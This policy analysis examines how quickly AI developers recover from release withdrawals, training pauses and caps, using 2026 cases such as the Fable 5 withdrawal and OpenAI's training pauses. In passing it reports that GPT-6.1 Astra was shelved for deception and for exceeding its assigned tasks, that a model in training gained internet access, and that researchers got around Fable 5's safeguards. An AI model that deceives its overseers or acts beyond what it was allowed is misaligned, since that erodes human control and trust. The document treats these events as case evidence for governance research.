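The equation also implies that faster forgetting leads to a worse restart but a shorter recovery, provided the factory can afford to run at full speed while it relearns. Suppose a factory has been producing at a steady rate for years, stops for 12 months and then restarts at its old rate. With 96% retention, it restarts with 61% of its old experience and needs about 33 months to get within a tenth of the old level. With 75% retention, it restarts with only 3% but needs about eight months, because its experience was never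 worth more than four months' output and so it has much less to rebuild.

### What could an AI developer forget?

No comparable estimate seems to exist for an AI developer, so we need to ask which parts of its work depend on skills like those of weapons designers and aircraft workers.

Knowing how to run a very large training job is the most obvious example of know-how that could be lost. These jobs use tens of thousands of chips, and a faulty one can stop the run or carry on and produce slightly wrong numbers. Engineers also watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. If the loss suddenly jumps, the cause may be bad data, a programming mistake, a broken chip or too large an adjustment to the model. Engineers can wait for the loss to settle, go back to an earlier save and skip some data, or make the adjustments smaller. A manual can list these options, but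 it is harder to write down how an experienced engineer tells from the loss curve which one to use.

Nuclear weapons designers had the same trouble with their tests. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the data mostly gave the sum of what had happened over a period of time, so several different models could explain it. Training loss is a similar summary. But engineers can inspect a training run far more easily than designers could inspect a nuclear explosion, so more of the diagnosis should be explicit.

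Choosing experiments takes another sort of judgment. Researchers test ideas on small models because large runs are expensive, then guess which improvements will hold at full size. Only a large run shows whether they were right. At Livermore, senior designers decided which proposals reached a nuclear test, and perhaps one in twenty did. If AI laboratories make such choices in a similar way, a training cap could erode this skill even if small experiments continue, because researchers couldn't check their guesses at a larger size.

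Teams also have routines and shared knowledge, such as which alarms they can ignore, who understands an old piece of software and when to wake that person up. An organisation can lose this knowledge by moving people into different jobs, even if everyone keeps their own skills. In an extreme case, Lockheed's union contract let senior workers move into other jobs when a position opened or closed, and a single vacancy could shift as many as ten people. Benkard thinks this increased the company's loss of know-how, since the people who moved had to retrain.

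Know-how is much easier to preserve in AI than in weapons or aircraft work. AI's main products are software and numbers, which a computer can copy exactly, whereas no two explosive castings are quite the same. The developer's code, settings and logs preserve much of what a factory would lose. AI teams can also practise easily, by starting a small training run on any working day, while weapons designers under a test ban can never set off even a small bomb for practice.

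But a developer that resumes after a long stop will rarely repeat the old job. It will probably want to train a larger model on newer chips, and only some of its old experience will apply. By Lockheed's figures, a factory that closed for a year and reopened to build a new version of its product would have 61% of its experience left. About 70% of that would apply to the new version, leaving 43% of the original experience. A developer that never stopped also has to learn the new chips, so the restraint causes only the first loss, the experience forgotten during the stop. If methods change fast enough, much of what the team forgot would have been out of date anyway.

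### People who leave and people who stop practising

A developer can lose know-how because people leave or because those who stay get out of practice, and the remedies are different. Suppose that in each month of a pause, 2% of Alder's engineers leave and the skills of the rest fade by 1%.

| What Alder does during a 12-month pause | Engineers still there | Skill each has kept | Know-how left |
|---|---|---|---|
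| Nothing | 78% | 89% | 70% |
| Holds regular practice runs | 78% | 100% | 78% |
| Pays everyone enough to stay | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, departures matter more than fading skills, so Alder should first spend money on keeping people. If fewer people left and skills faded faster, practice runs would be a better use of the money.

The evidence doesn't settle whether more know-how is usually lost through people leaving or through people forgetting. Benkard emphasises turnover and layoffs, but adds that individual workers may also forget, because some tasks on an aircraft are rarely repeated. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that hiring and departures contributed little to changes in productivity in the wartime shipyards. Retirements and departures clearly mattered at the Fogbank plant, but nobody had made the material for years, so forgetting may have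 mattered too.

Staff can also leave all at once when a factory closes, in which case most of the know-how is lost in the first weeks and a longer closure adds little to the loss. That would fit the older research RAND cited, in which longer gaps did not lead to higher unit costs. For AI, the decision to lay people off would then matter more than whether a pause lasts 12 or 18 months.

An average departure rate is misleading when only a few people know something important. If 2% of engineers leave each month, each engineer has about a 22% chance of leaving within a year. If only one of them knows how to recover a certain kind of failed run, Alder has the same chance of losing that knowledge. If three people know it and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that all three go is about 1%. Training two more people could therefore help more than writing a detailed manual, though it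 helps much less if a rival hires the whole team at once.

The loss of know-how also depends on whether the rival stops. If Alder alone pauses, many of its engineers may leave, because they can easily find similar work elsewhere. They would stay in practice there, and Alder might be able to hire them back if it paid enough. If every developer stops training, engineers have fewer places to go and may be easier to keep, but nobody practises on large runs. After a long collective halt, there might be no experienced team left to hire. Universities, cloud companies and other users of large computing clusters would still preserve some of the skills, just as nuclear power stations would preserve some of the skills used in making bombs.

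### When an AI model holds the know-how

Equipment can replace skills that only a few people once had. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but manufacturers later built the procedure into equipment that anyone with modest training can use. If the same happens to AI research, a developer could lose many of its engineers and still restart quickly.

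Programming work is already shifting from people to AI. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Research work has shifted less. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

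The 26% figure is the more informative one for how much know-how people retain. Code is explicit once written, no matter who wrote it, and most of the tacit skill lies in deciding what to build, which results to trust and what to try next. By Anthropic's figures, people were still leading about three quarters of that work in August 2026. If work had paused then, people would still have had most of the necessary judgment, although engineers were writing little of the code themselves.

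A saved model keeps its skills while work is stopped, whereas engineers may get out of practice or take other jobs. An AI agent that runs a training job can also keep a full record of its commands and their results, including many small decisions that a human engineer would not write down. This should make it easier to restart the work, as long as the developer is still allowed to use the model. A release pause would normally allow that, as would a training pause that covers only new runs.

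Some restraints would also take away the model, as OpenAI's summer 2026 restrictions partly did in its research clusters. Under a longer restriction of that kind, a developer might have to fall back on an older model or on people who had handed the work over to AI. At Lockheed's rate of forgetting, which is only a rough guide here, someone who stopped practising six months ago would have kept 78% of their skill, and someone who stopped three years ago only 23%. Withdrawing a model would therefore do more damage after several years of automation than it would have done in 2026.

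Supervising a model gives engineers some practice, but perhaps poor practice, because an engineer who approves the model's repair to a failed run sees the answer without having to find it. The weapons designers of the late 1950s also came to trust their programs more as they had fewer chances to see them fail. A developer can check whether its engineers are coming to rely too much on the model, before or during a restraint, by occasionally giving them a failed run to diagnose without its help and comparing how long they take from year to year.

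## How easily can a paused model release be resumed?

A developer that pauses a release keeps the model, the chips and most of the staff, so it has little to rebuild. The best-documented case is from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models for almost three weeks and then brought them back.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

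Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day, Friday 12 June. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control order barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

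The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

The government imposed this restraint, and Anthropic opposed it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that a narrow flaw in the safeguards was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a service can return once a restraint is lifted, but much weaker evidence of when a company that had paused by choice would decide to resume.

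### Eighteen days for consent, one for the switch

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. To restore it, Anthropic had to get the government's consent, build a new safeguard and turn the service back on.

| Part of the interruption | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Government consent | 18 days | 14 days, for selected US organisations only |
| New safeguard | Finished at some point in the same 18 days | The government limited who could use the model |
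| Switching on | About 1 day | At most 4 days |

The order gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to learn through talks what would satisfy the government. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

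Anthropic does not say when it finished the classifier, so the 18 days can't be divided between W, the time needed to meet the condition, and L, the further wait for a decision. The return of Mythos 5 suggests that the classifier was not the only obstacle. The government approved that model first, on 26 June, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the approval covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

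Switching the service on (R) was quick even through another company's computers. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Fable 5 already responded through one of Amazon's routes in a test that began at 2:50 a.m. US Eastern time on 1 July. A second route returned errors, and a third did not recognise the model, though the tester had not tried that route before the withdrawal. By then, Amazon listed Fable 5 in five of its regions, up from two on 10 June.

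ChatGPT's earlier suspension in Italy followed a similar course. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Unlike in the later case, the authority published a list of conditions, about two weeks after its order. OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check, and restored the service on 28 April. The interruption lasted four weeks, and most of that time again went on agreeing and meeting conditions.

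Perez (2026) surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI in *The Law of Stop* and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains when operation may resume. A developer ordered to stop a system may therefore have no defined conditions it can meet to resume.

### What the pause left behind

Fable 5 returned with its abilities intact but with a stricter classifier screening requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of restricted coding and refusals on basic biology questions. A customer who used Fable 5 for security work might reasonably say that the old service had not fully returned.

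Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant allocation of computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter, seen by Reuters and reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, that Anthropic would also work with the government on standards for releases and report any malicious activity. An official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. So although Anthropic regained its old models, it now has less freedom to release new ones.

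Nobody has published what the restart cost. FutureSearch forecast the effect on Anthropic's value to investors, which doesn't measure that cost. Its pessimistic valuation was about $627 billion during the ban and recovered towards $720 billion afterwards, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch estimated that roughly half to three quarters of the loss in its pessimistic scenarios had been reversed. It expected some of the rest to remain because the government could issue such an order again.

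### Releases that OpenAI held back

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request. Perez notes that the request was based on voluntary agreements and that OpenAI complied under protest. A small group of vetted partners had access during the delay. News of the delay broke on 26 June and the model was released publicly on 9 July, so the public waited about two weeks, almost as long as for the return of Fable 5. A company that agrees to a government's request may find it almost as hard to resume as one under an order, because going ahead without approval could lead to an order.

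The delay of GPT-6 Astra was more clearly the company's own choice. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also strengthened its protections against cyber abuse. It released the model on 3 September 2026, first to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days.

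OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

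In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers got a successor less than two months after the date planned for GPT-6.1. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did.

A release pause can be permanent even if it is easy to undo. OpenAI has not resumed the release of GPT-6.1, although it was back at the frontier within about two months. It could presumably still release the model if it kept the weights, but it has little reason to now that it sells a newer one.

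### How a withheld model goes stale

A stored model keeps its capabilities but loses ground as other models improve. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, each year of delay leaves a model about 14 points further behind the trend when it is released.

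| Time withheld | Points further behind the trend |
|---|---|
| 19 days, as for Fable 5 | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 7 |
| 1 year | 14 |
| 2 years | 28 |

Suppose Alder finishes a model that is five points ahead of every rival. If rivals improve at the trend rate of 14 points a year, they catch up in a little over four months. After that, Alder can still release the model, but buyers can get a better one elsewhere.

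The frontier moves in jumps, so a particular delay may lose a developer much more or less ground than the average. GPT-6 Astra held the record of 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, a rise of five points in 67 days, or about twice the trend rate. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2.

Prices can also fall during a pause. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. If Alder had held back an equivalent of Fable 5.1 until Fable 5.2 came out, it would have faced a better competitor that charged 20% less.

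Commercial models are also available for only a short time. Google Cloud promises not to retire Fable 5 before 8 June 2027, a year after launch. The June withdrawal took up about 5% of that year, and a six-month withdrawal would have taken up half.

Fable 5 lost little ground to its main rival, GPT-5.6, because the government was delaying that model too. Fable 5 was back on sale eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public. Anthropic had planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge by use, partly because it was short of computing power, but it reversed that plan for its more expensive subscriptions from 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

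A withheld model loses value as it ages, but it can also become safer to release. Anthropic has proposed grading a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, partly by how much it helps an attacker beyond tools that are already available. By that measure, the same jailbreak of the same model becomes less serious as other models catch up. A developer that withholds a model because of what it could add to attackers' abilities may find after a year that it would add very little. The developer can then meet its condition for resuming the release without adding safeguards, though by then few customers may want the model.

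A model can become outdated during a pause without its developer falling behind. If Alder keeps training, it can skip the old model and release its newest one, as OpenAI did. If Alder has also stopped training, the outdated model is still the best it has.

### Why published weights are different

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a model that it intended to publish for download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI called the delay indefinite, but it could end the delay whenever it liked, and it published the weights on 5 August, less than a month later.

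Anthropic could shut Fable 5 down in under five hours because every request went through computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. That control also made the repair possible, because the new classifier sits between the user and the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, users could have kept running their own copies without any classifier. An order to Anthropic would have done little more than stop new downloads from its site.

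Even when a model runs on the developer's own servers, withdrawing it does not undo every effect of its release. Users keep the answers they have already received, and a competitor may have used some of them to train another model. In the case of Fable 5, people had only three days to collect answers before the withdrawal. Withholding a model also has a lasting effect, because users who get it a year late have permanently lost a year of using it.

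### Scores for release pauses

The scores below apply if the developer keeps the weights private and continues training. The evidence comes from pauses that lasted weeks, so every score for a pause of years is an inference.

| Axis | Pause of weeks | Pause of years (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | About a day on the developer's own service, perhaps longer through some cloud routes | Days or weeks to release a newer model; perhaps months for the old one |
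| Cost to restore | Low (inferred) | Low for a newer model, moderate for the old one |
| Third-party dependence | Low if the developer chose the pause, high if a government imposed it | Medium if chosen, high if imposed |
| Tacit capacity lost | Low (inferred) | Low if other models stay on sale, medium if none do |

The holding cost should be low in both cases, because the chips that would have served the withheld model can do other work. But after a long pause those chips may be busy, and a developer as short of computing power as Anthropic was in July 2026 would have to take them from something else.

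An old model may take months to bring back because the chips and software it ran on may no longer be in use. Attackers will also have had years to improve their methods, so the developer would need to test the safeguards and probably rebuild them. Dependence on third parties rises to medium, even if the developer chose to pause, because customers will have built their products around other companies' models.

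The low score for lost know-how is based on how quickly Anthropic repaired and restarted Fable 5. The people who had built its safeguards were still at the company, and Anthropic had doubled their number in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's other models also stayed on sale, so the engineers who ran the service kept doing that work. After several years without any public model, a developer might still train models well but have little recent experience of serving millions of users or dealing with people who try to get around its safeguards.

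The scope of a pause matters most when the pause is long. Anthropic could afford to lose Fable 5 for a few weeks because it was still selling everything else. A developer that released no new models for several years would be selling aging models against competitors' newer ones. Unless investors covered the lost income, it would eventually have to cut back its training too.

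## How easily can capped or paused training be resumed?

A developer that stops training keeps its models, code and chips, but it has to find other work for the chips and the people who ran them. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, for two weeks and then for 11 days. It spent both pauses on security work and reported no trouble returning machines or staff to training.

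### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's August pause was a response to both a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. That evidence also slowed the model's release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety policy committed the company to pausing development at that threshold, and it had never before paused any of its development over safety.

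On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, during which engineers hardened the research systems, staged attacks on them and extended monitoring. The largest planned run was still on hold then. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended before the largest run went ahead. OpenAI gave safety research priority over the other jobs awaiting clearance to move to more secure systems. It mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

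The September pause began after a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models and running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT available to the public. These details come from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), which dates the incident to 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake, since the 11 days fit only the later date.

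Anthropic also paused some advanced training that summer (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). According to Beijing Business Today, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work so they had useful work during the pause.

### New safeguards took most of the time

The September interruption lasted 11 days in all, so the restart (R) took at most 11 days and probably far less. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it also moved training into offline environments. All this work added something new, so it counts towards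 meeting the condition for lifting the pause (W).

The same is true of the largest run in August, which was on hold until there was better evidence about the models' behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve. If so, the company would have had to do some of this work anyway, and pausing added only the time lost by doing it while training was stopped.

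Repeating discarded training counts as restoration. OpenAI decided not to continue the run in which the September incident happened and to begin a new one with more alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as intended. A saved file would have let the old run continue from the same point, but the company no longer wanted that model. If the old run had lasted 30 days, repeating those 30 days would restore lost progress, and any additional alignment training would be a new safeguard. A developer that stops because of a model's behaviour is more likely to face this loss than one that stops because of a treaty.

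OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its condition. In October two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several vulnerabilities in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes. If restarting had required their approval, the pause might have lasted longer, and ending it would have depended more on third parties.

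### What the safeguards cost after the restart

OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, which varies a lot between kinds of work, continues after a restart. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has 60,000 chips for work that needs such monitoring. It needs one monitoring chip for every five that do the work, so 10,000 chips monitor the other 50,000, and Alder gets about 17% less work from the same total. If its computing power doubles every six months, it makes up the loss in about seven weeks, but it stays that far behind its old schedule for as long as the monitoring lasts.

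The restart also brought new conditions for later runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Each new model can therefore face a short wait even when no pause is in force.

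Some of the new equipment could make future pauses smaller. OpenAI can now stop a single job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so it has less reason to stop all its jobs.

### Why a cap is easier to lift

Suppose Alder has 80,000 chips, and its largest training run used all of them for three months. A regulator then caps each run at an eighth of that size. Alder can train eight smaller models side by side for the same three months, so its chips stay busy and its engineers keep training models. When the cap ends, Alder reconnects the chips as one cluster and starts a full-size run. That run takes three months, but it would have taken as long without the cap, so those months don't count toward the time to restore.

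The lower the cap, the more engineers would lose the judgment needed for very large runs. Engineers limited to runs half the old size would lose little of it, while those limited to a thousandth of that size would lose nearly as much as they would in a pause.

Under a full pause, Alder has to use its chips for something other than training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a laboratory normally gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In one version of a pause, all the computing power goes to customers. In the other, capability research's 50% goes to safety research, raising its share to 55%.

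Chips from a paused training run could earn money by serving customers. In September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company with such a shortage could switch the chips to serving customers within days, and the extra income might exceed the holding cost. But it would have to take the chips back to restart training, which could mean turning subscribers away or buying out contracts.

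Moving the chips to safety research brings in no revenue, but it makes training easier to restart. No customers lose service when the chips return to training, and researchers who test and adjust existing models keep many of the skills they need to train new ones. The regulator would have to check that the work really was safety research, which is harder than checking that nobody is training at all.

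After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI had smaller training runs under way while the largest one waited, which is close to how a cap works. A developer can use this stage to test its equipment and staff before committing to a full-size run.

### Chips that arrive during a pause

Chips that a developer ordered before a pause may keep arriving during it. Once the pause ends, the developer can train with far more computing power than it had when it stopped. People who write about AI pauses call this surplus a compute overhang.

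*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it is training. It also assumes diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. The table applies these assumptions to pauses of different lengths.

| Length of pause | Computing power compared with the start | Share needed to repeat the old schedule | Research speed if the laboratory uses its usual half |
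|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 50% | The same |
| 6 months | 2 times | 25% | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 12.5% | 2 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 3.1% | 4 times |

After a year's pause, an eighth of the laboratory's computing power does as much as half of it did before. With that eighth, the laboratory can reach every level of capability exactly one year later than it would have without the pause. The rest is available for customers or safety research. If the laboratory goes back to using half, it initially progresses at twice its old speed.

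The assumption that computing power grows steadily is doubtful for a long pause. In this scenario capability research normally takes half of all computing power, and a laboratory that cannot do such research may buy fewer chips. If its computing power doubled only once a year, repeating the old schedule after a one-year pause would take 25% of that power, rather than 12.5% under the assumed growth. Investors might also withdraw. Chips that the developer bought to serve customers may sit in many small sites, which makes them harder to use for one large run.

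### Could fear of a jump keep a pause in place?

An overhang speeds up restoration but may delay the decision to allow it. Matthew Barnett argued this in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. (He is not the Barnett who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* with Scher.) If governments paused AI development because they feared rapid progress, lifting the pause could bring even faster progress, because developers would put several years' worth of new chips to use at once. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump officials would fear, so a pause they meant to be temporary could become indefinite.

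In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, looked for cases in which something held a technology back while its inputs kept improving, and progress then jumped when the obstacle went away. He found no clear example.

His result is weak evidence against a large jump following, because governments have seldom banned the use of a technology while letting its main input grow 16-fold in two years. Barnett's argument also depends only on the fear of a jump, which could lead officials to keep a pause in place even if the jump would never have come.

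A government could limit the jump by raising a cap in steps, as Finke's treaty would. It could also let developers use only the share of computing power they need to repeat the old schedule, which would be about 3% after two years. Progress would then resume at its old speed. Developers would have a strong reason to ask for more, and inspectors would need to see how each one used its chips, so this limit would be easier to arrange if monitoring were already in place.

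There may also be pressure in the other direction, since companies with many underused chips would gain a great deal from a restart, and the gain grows with the overhang. OpenAI's pauses were too short to test either effect, because computing power that doubles every six months grows by only about 4% in 11 days.

### How much of a lead does a pause use up?

In the first Alder and Birch example, Birch was six points behind, gained one point a month on its own, and caught up six months after Alder stopped. Gan's longer estimate of 12 months depends on how much the rival learns from the leader, whose methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs.

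Let G be the gap when the leader stops, a the rival's progress from its own research each month, and d the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If a and d stay constant, the rival catches up after

T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that of Birch's one point a month, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from Alder. Then G is 6, a is 0.2 and d is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, which makes T about 12 months.

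| Months after Alder stops | Alder's lead in points | Birch's speed in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Most of the loss comes early. Alder has lost half its lead in under four months, although Birch needs a year to draw level.

If Alder resumes after six months at its old speed of one point a month, its lead grows again, because Birch is now gaining less than half a point a month. A year after the restart, Alder would be about 5.2 points ahead, and its lead would eventually approach six points. In the simpler example, where Birch made all its progress alone, the lead never came back. So whether a developer can regain a lost lead without working faster than before depends on how much its rival relies on it for progress.

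In a mutual pause, the gap stays at six points, but catch-up time falls as both sides add chips. The next table compares the formula's results, assuming Birch's own research speed doubles every year, with those of Gan's fuller model.

| When the rival starts again | Its own research, in points a month | Catch-up time by the formula | Catch-up time in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.2 | 12.1 months | 12 months |
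| After 1 year | 0.4 | 8.2 months | 8.61 months |
| After 2 years | 0.8 | 5.2 months | 5.74 months |

The 12-month figure is an input to Gan's model. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader. Gan chose the rate of learning to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up. The fit implies that the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, a share nobody has measured. In the simpler formula, a 12-month catch-up would imply 94% if the rival were four months behind and 58% if it were eight.

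Other assumptions matter as much. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months in both countries throughout the pause, which doubles research speed every year, and that more capable models also speed up research. The rival is assumed to keep learning from the leader's existing work at the same rate even after a two-year pause, although it might well have learned most of what it could by then. The leader is assumed to do nothing while the rival catches up. Gan describes the numbers as an illustration, and they are most useful for showing how the catch-up time changes with the assumptions. If research speed doubled every two years, the formula would give a catch-up time of about ten months after a one-year pause instead of eight. If Alder halved the rate at which its methods reach Birch, perhaps through better security, Birch would need more than 16 months to catch up at the start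 instead of 12. But a rival that already had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, according to Gan.

Catch-up time also limits how slow a restart can safely be. Suppose a mutual pause ends and Birch has kept everything ready, while Alder needs six months to get its chips back and run trials. After a one-year pause, Birch needs 8.6 months to catch up, so Alder restarts with part of its lead left. After a two-year pause, Birch needs 5.7 months and passes Alder shortly before Alder restarts.

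Falling behind might not be permanent. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader stops training for 36 months while its rival continues. The rival passes the leader's old level, but the leader is still the first to build an AI that outperforms top human experts, less than four months after it restarts. The rival loses its main source of progress when it takes the lead, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. A leader that had lost its staff and chips during the pause could not count on recovering this way.

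A leader loses much less of its lead under a cap than under a pause. If a cap slowed Alder to half a point a month while Birch had no cap, Alder's lead would shrink towards 2.25 points and stay there. Birch could overtake only if Alder's speed fell below 0.2 points a month, Birch's own research speed. In Gan's calibrated model, a leader that uses 0.86% of its computing power for capability research is never overtaken, while one that uses 0.5% and gives more to safety can lose its lead after about 20 months. A training cap limits the size of each run, not the share of total computing power used for capability research, so these figures do not translate directly into a cap. They suggest, however, that a leader loses much more ground by stopping completely than by nearly stopping, provided that its rival depends heavily on it.

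According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation puts it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared safety standards that would require every developer to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold. These standards would protect a careful developer from rivals that skip the checks, though it could still lose ground to a rival that passed them sooner.

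### Research bans and deleted models

A pause in training leaves researchers free to write better software, clean up data and study the models they already have. A ban on capability research would stop that work too. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would restrict some research as well as training. A developer has a stock of ideas ready to test when an ordinary pause ends, but few new ones after a long research ban, and many of the people who would have produced them may have moved to other fields. Restoring the old pace could take years if the developer has to recruit and train a new research team. The mutual pause in Gan's model is a ban of this kind, with only safety research continuing, so progress after an ordinary pause might be faster than in the model.

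Deleting a model's weights forces the developer to train it again. Suppose Alder has to delete a model that took three months to train on its 80,000 chips, but may keep the data, code and logs. Retraining it on the same chips would take another three months. With four times as many chips, it might take a little over three weeks, if the work divides evenly among them. The total number of chip-hours would be the same, so at $2 an hour for each chip, Alder would pay about $350 million either way.

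Deleting a whole family of models would delay a developer for longer, because developers use older models to write training examples for newer ones and grade their answers. If Alder had to rebuild three generations in order, at three months each, it would need nine months with its old chips. Losing those models' help with writing code and running experiments would also slow the rebuilding.

The new model would not be an exact copy, so the developer would have to repeat its safety tests, and customers might find that their products behaved differently. But few developers would want an exact copy. If Alder had learned better methods since deleting the old weights, it could train a stronger model for the same money.

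Governments may like deleting a model's weights because a rival can't restart from a file that no longer exists. But it is hard to prove that no copy survives, since the weights of even a very large model fit on a few storage drives. Governments could instead leave a sealed copy with a trusted third party. Once that party agreed, restoring the model would take days instead of months.

### Scores for caps and pauses

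The target here is the developer's old level of capability and pace of progress. The scores apply if the developer keeps its model weights and construction of new data centers continues.

| Axis | Cap lasting years (all inferred) | Pause of weeks | Pause of years (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | Days or weeks to begin a full-size run | At most 11 days in OpenAI's September pause, probably less | Months, or longer if the research team has gone |
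| Cost to restore | Low | Low, unless the developer abandons a run (inferred) | Moderate if it kept its staff and chips, high if it did not |
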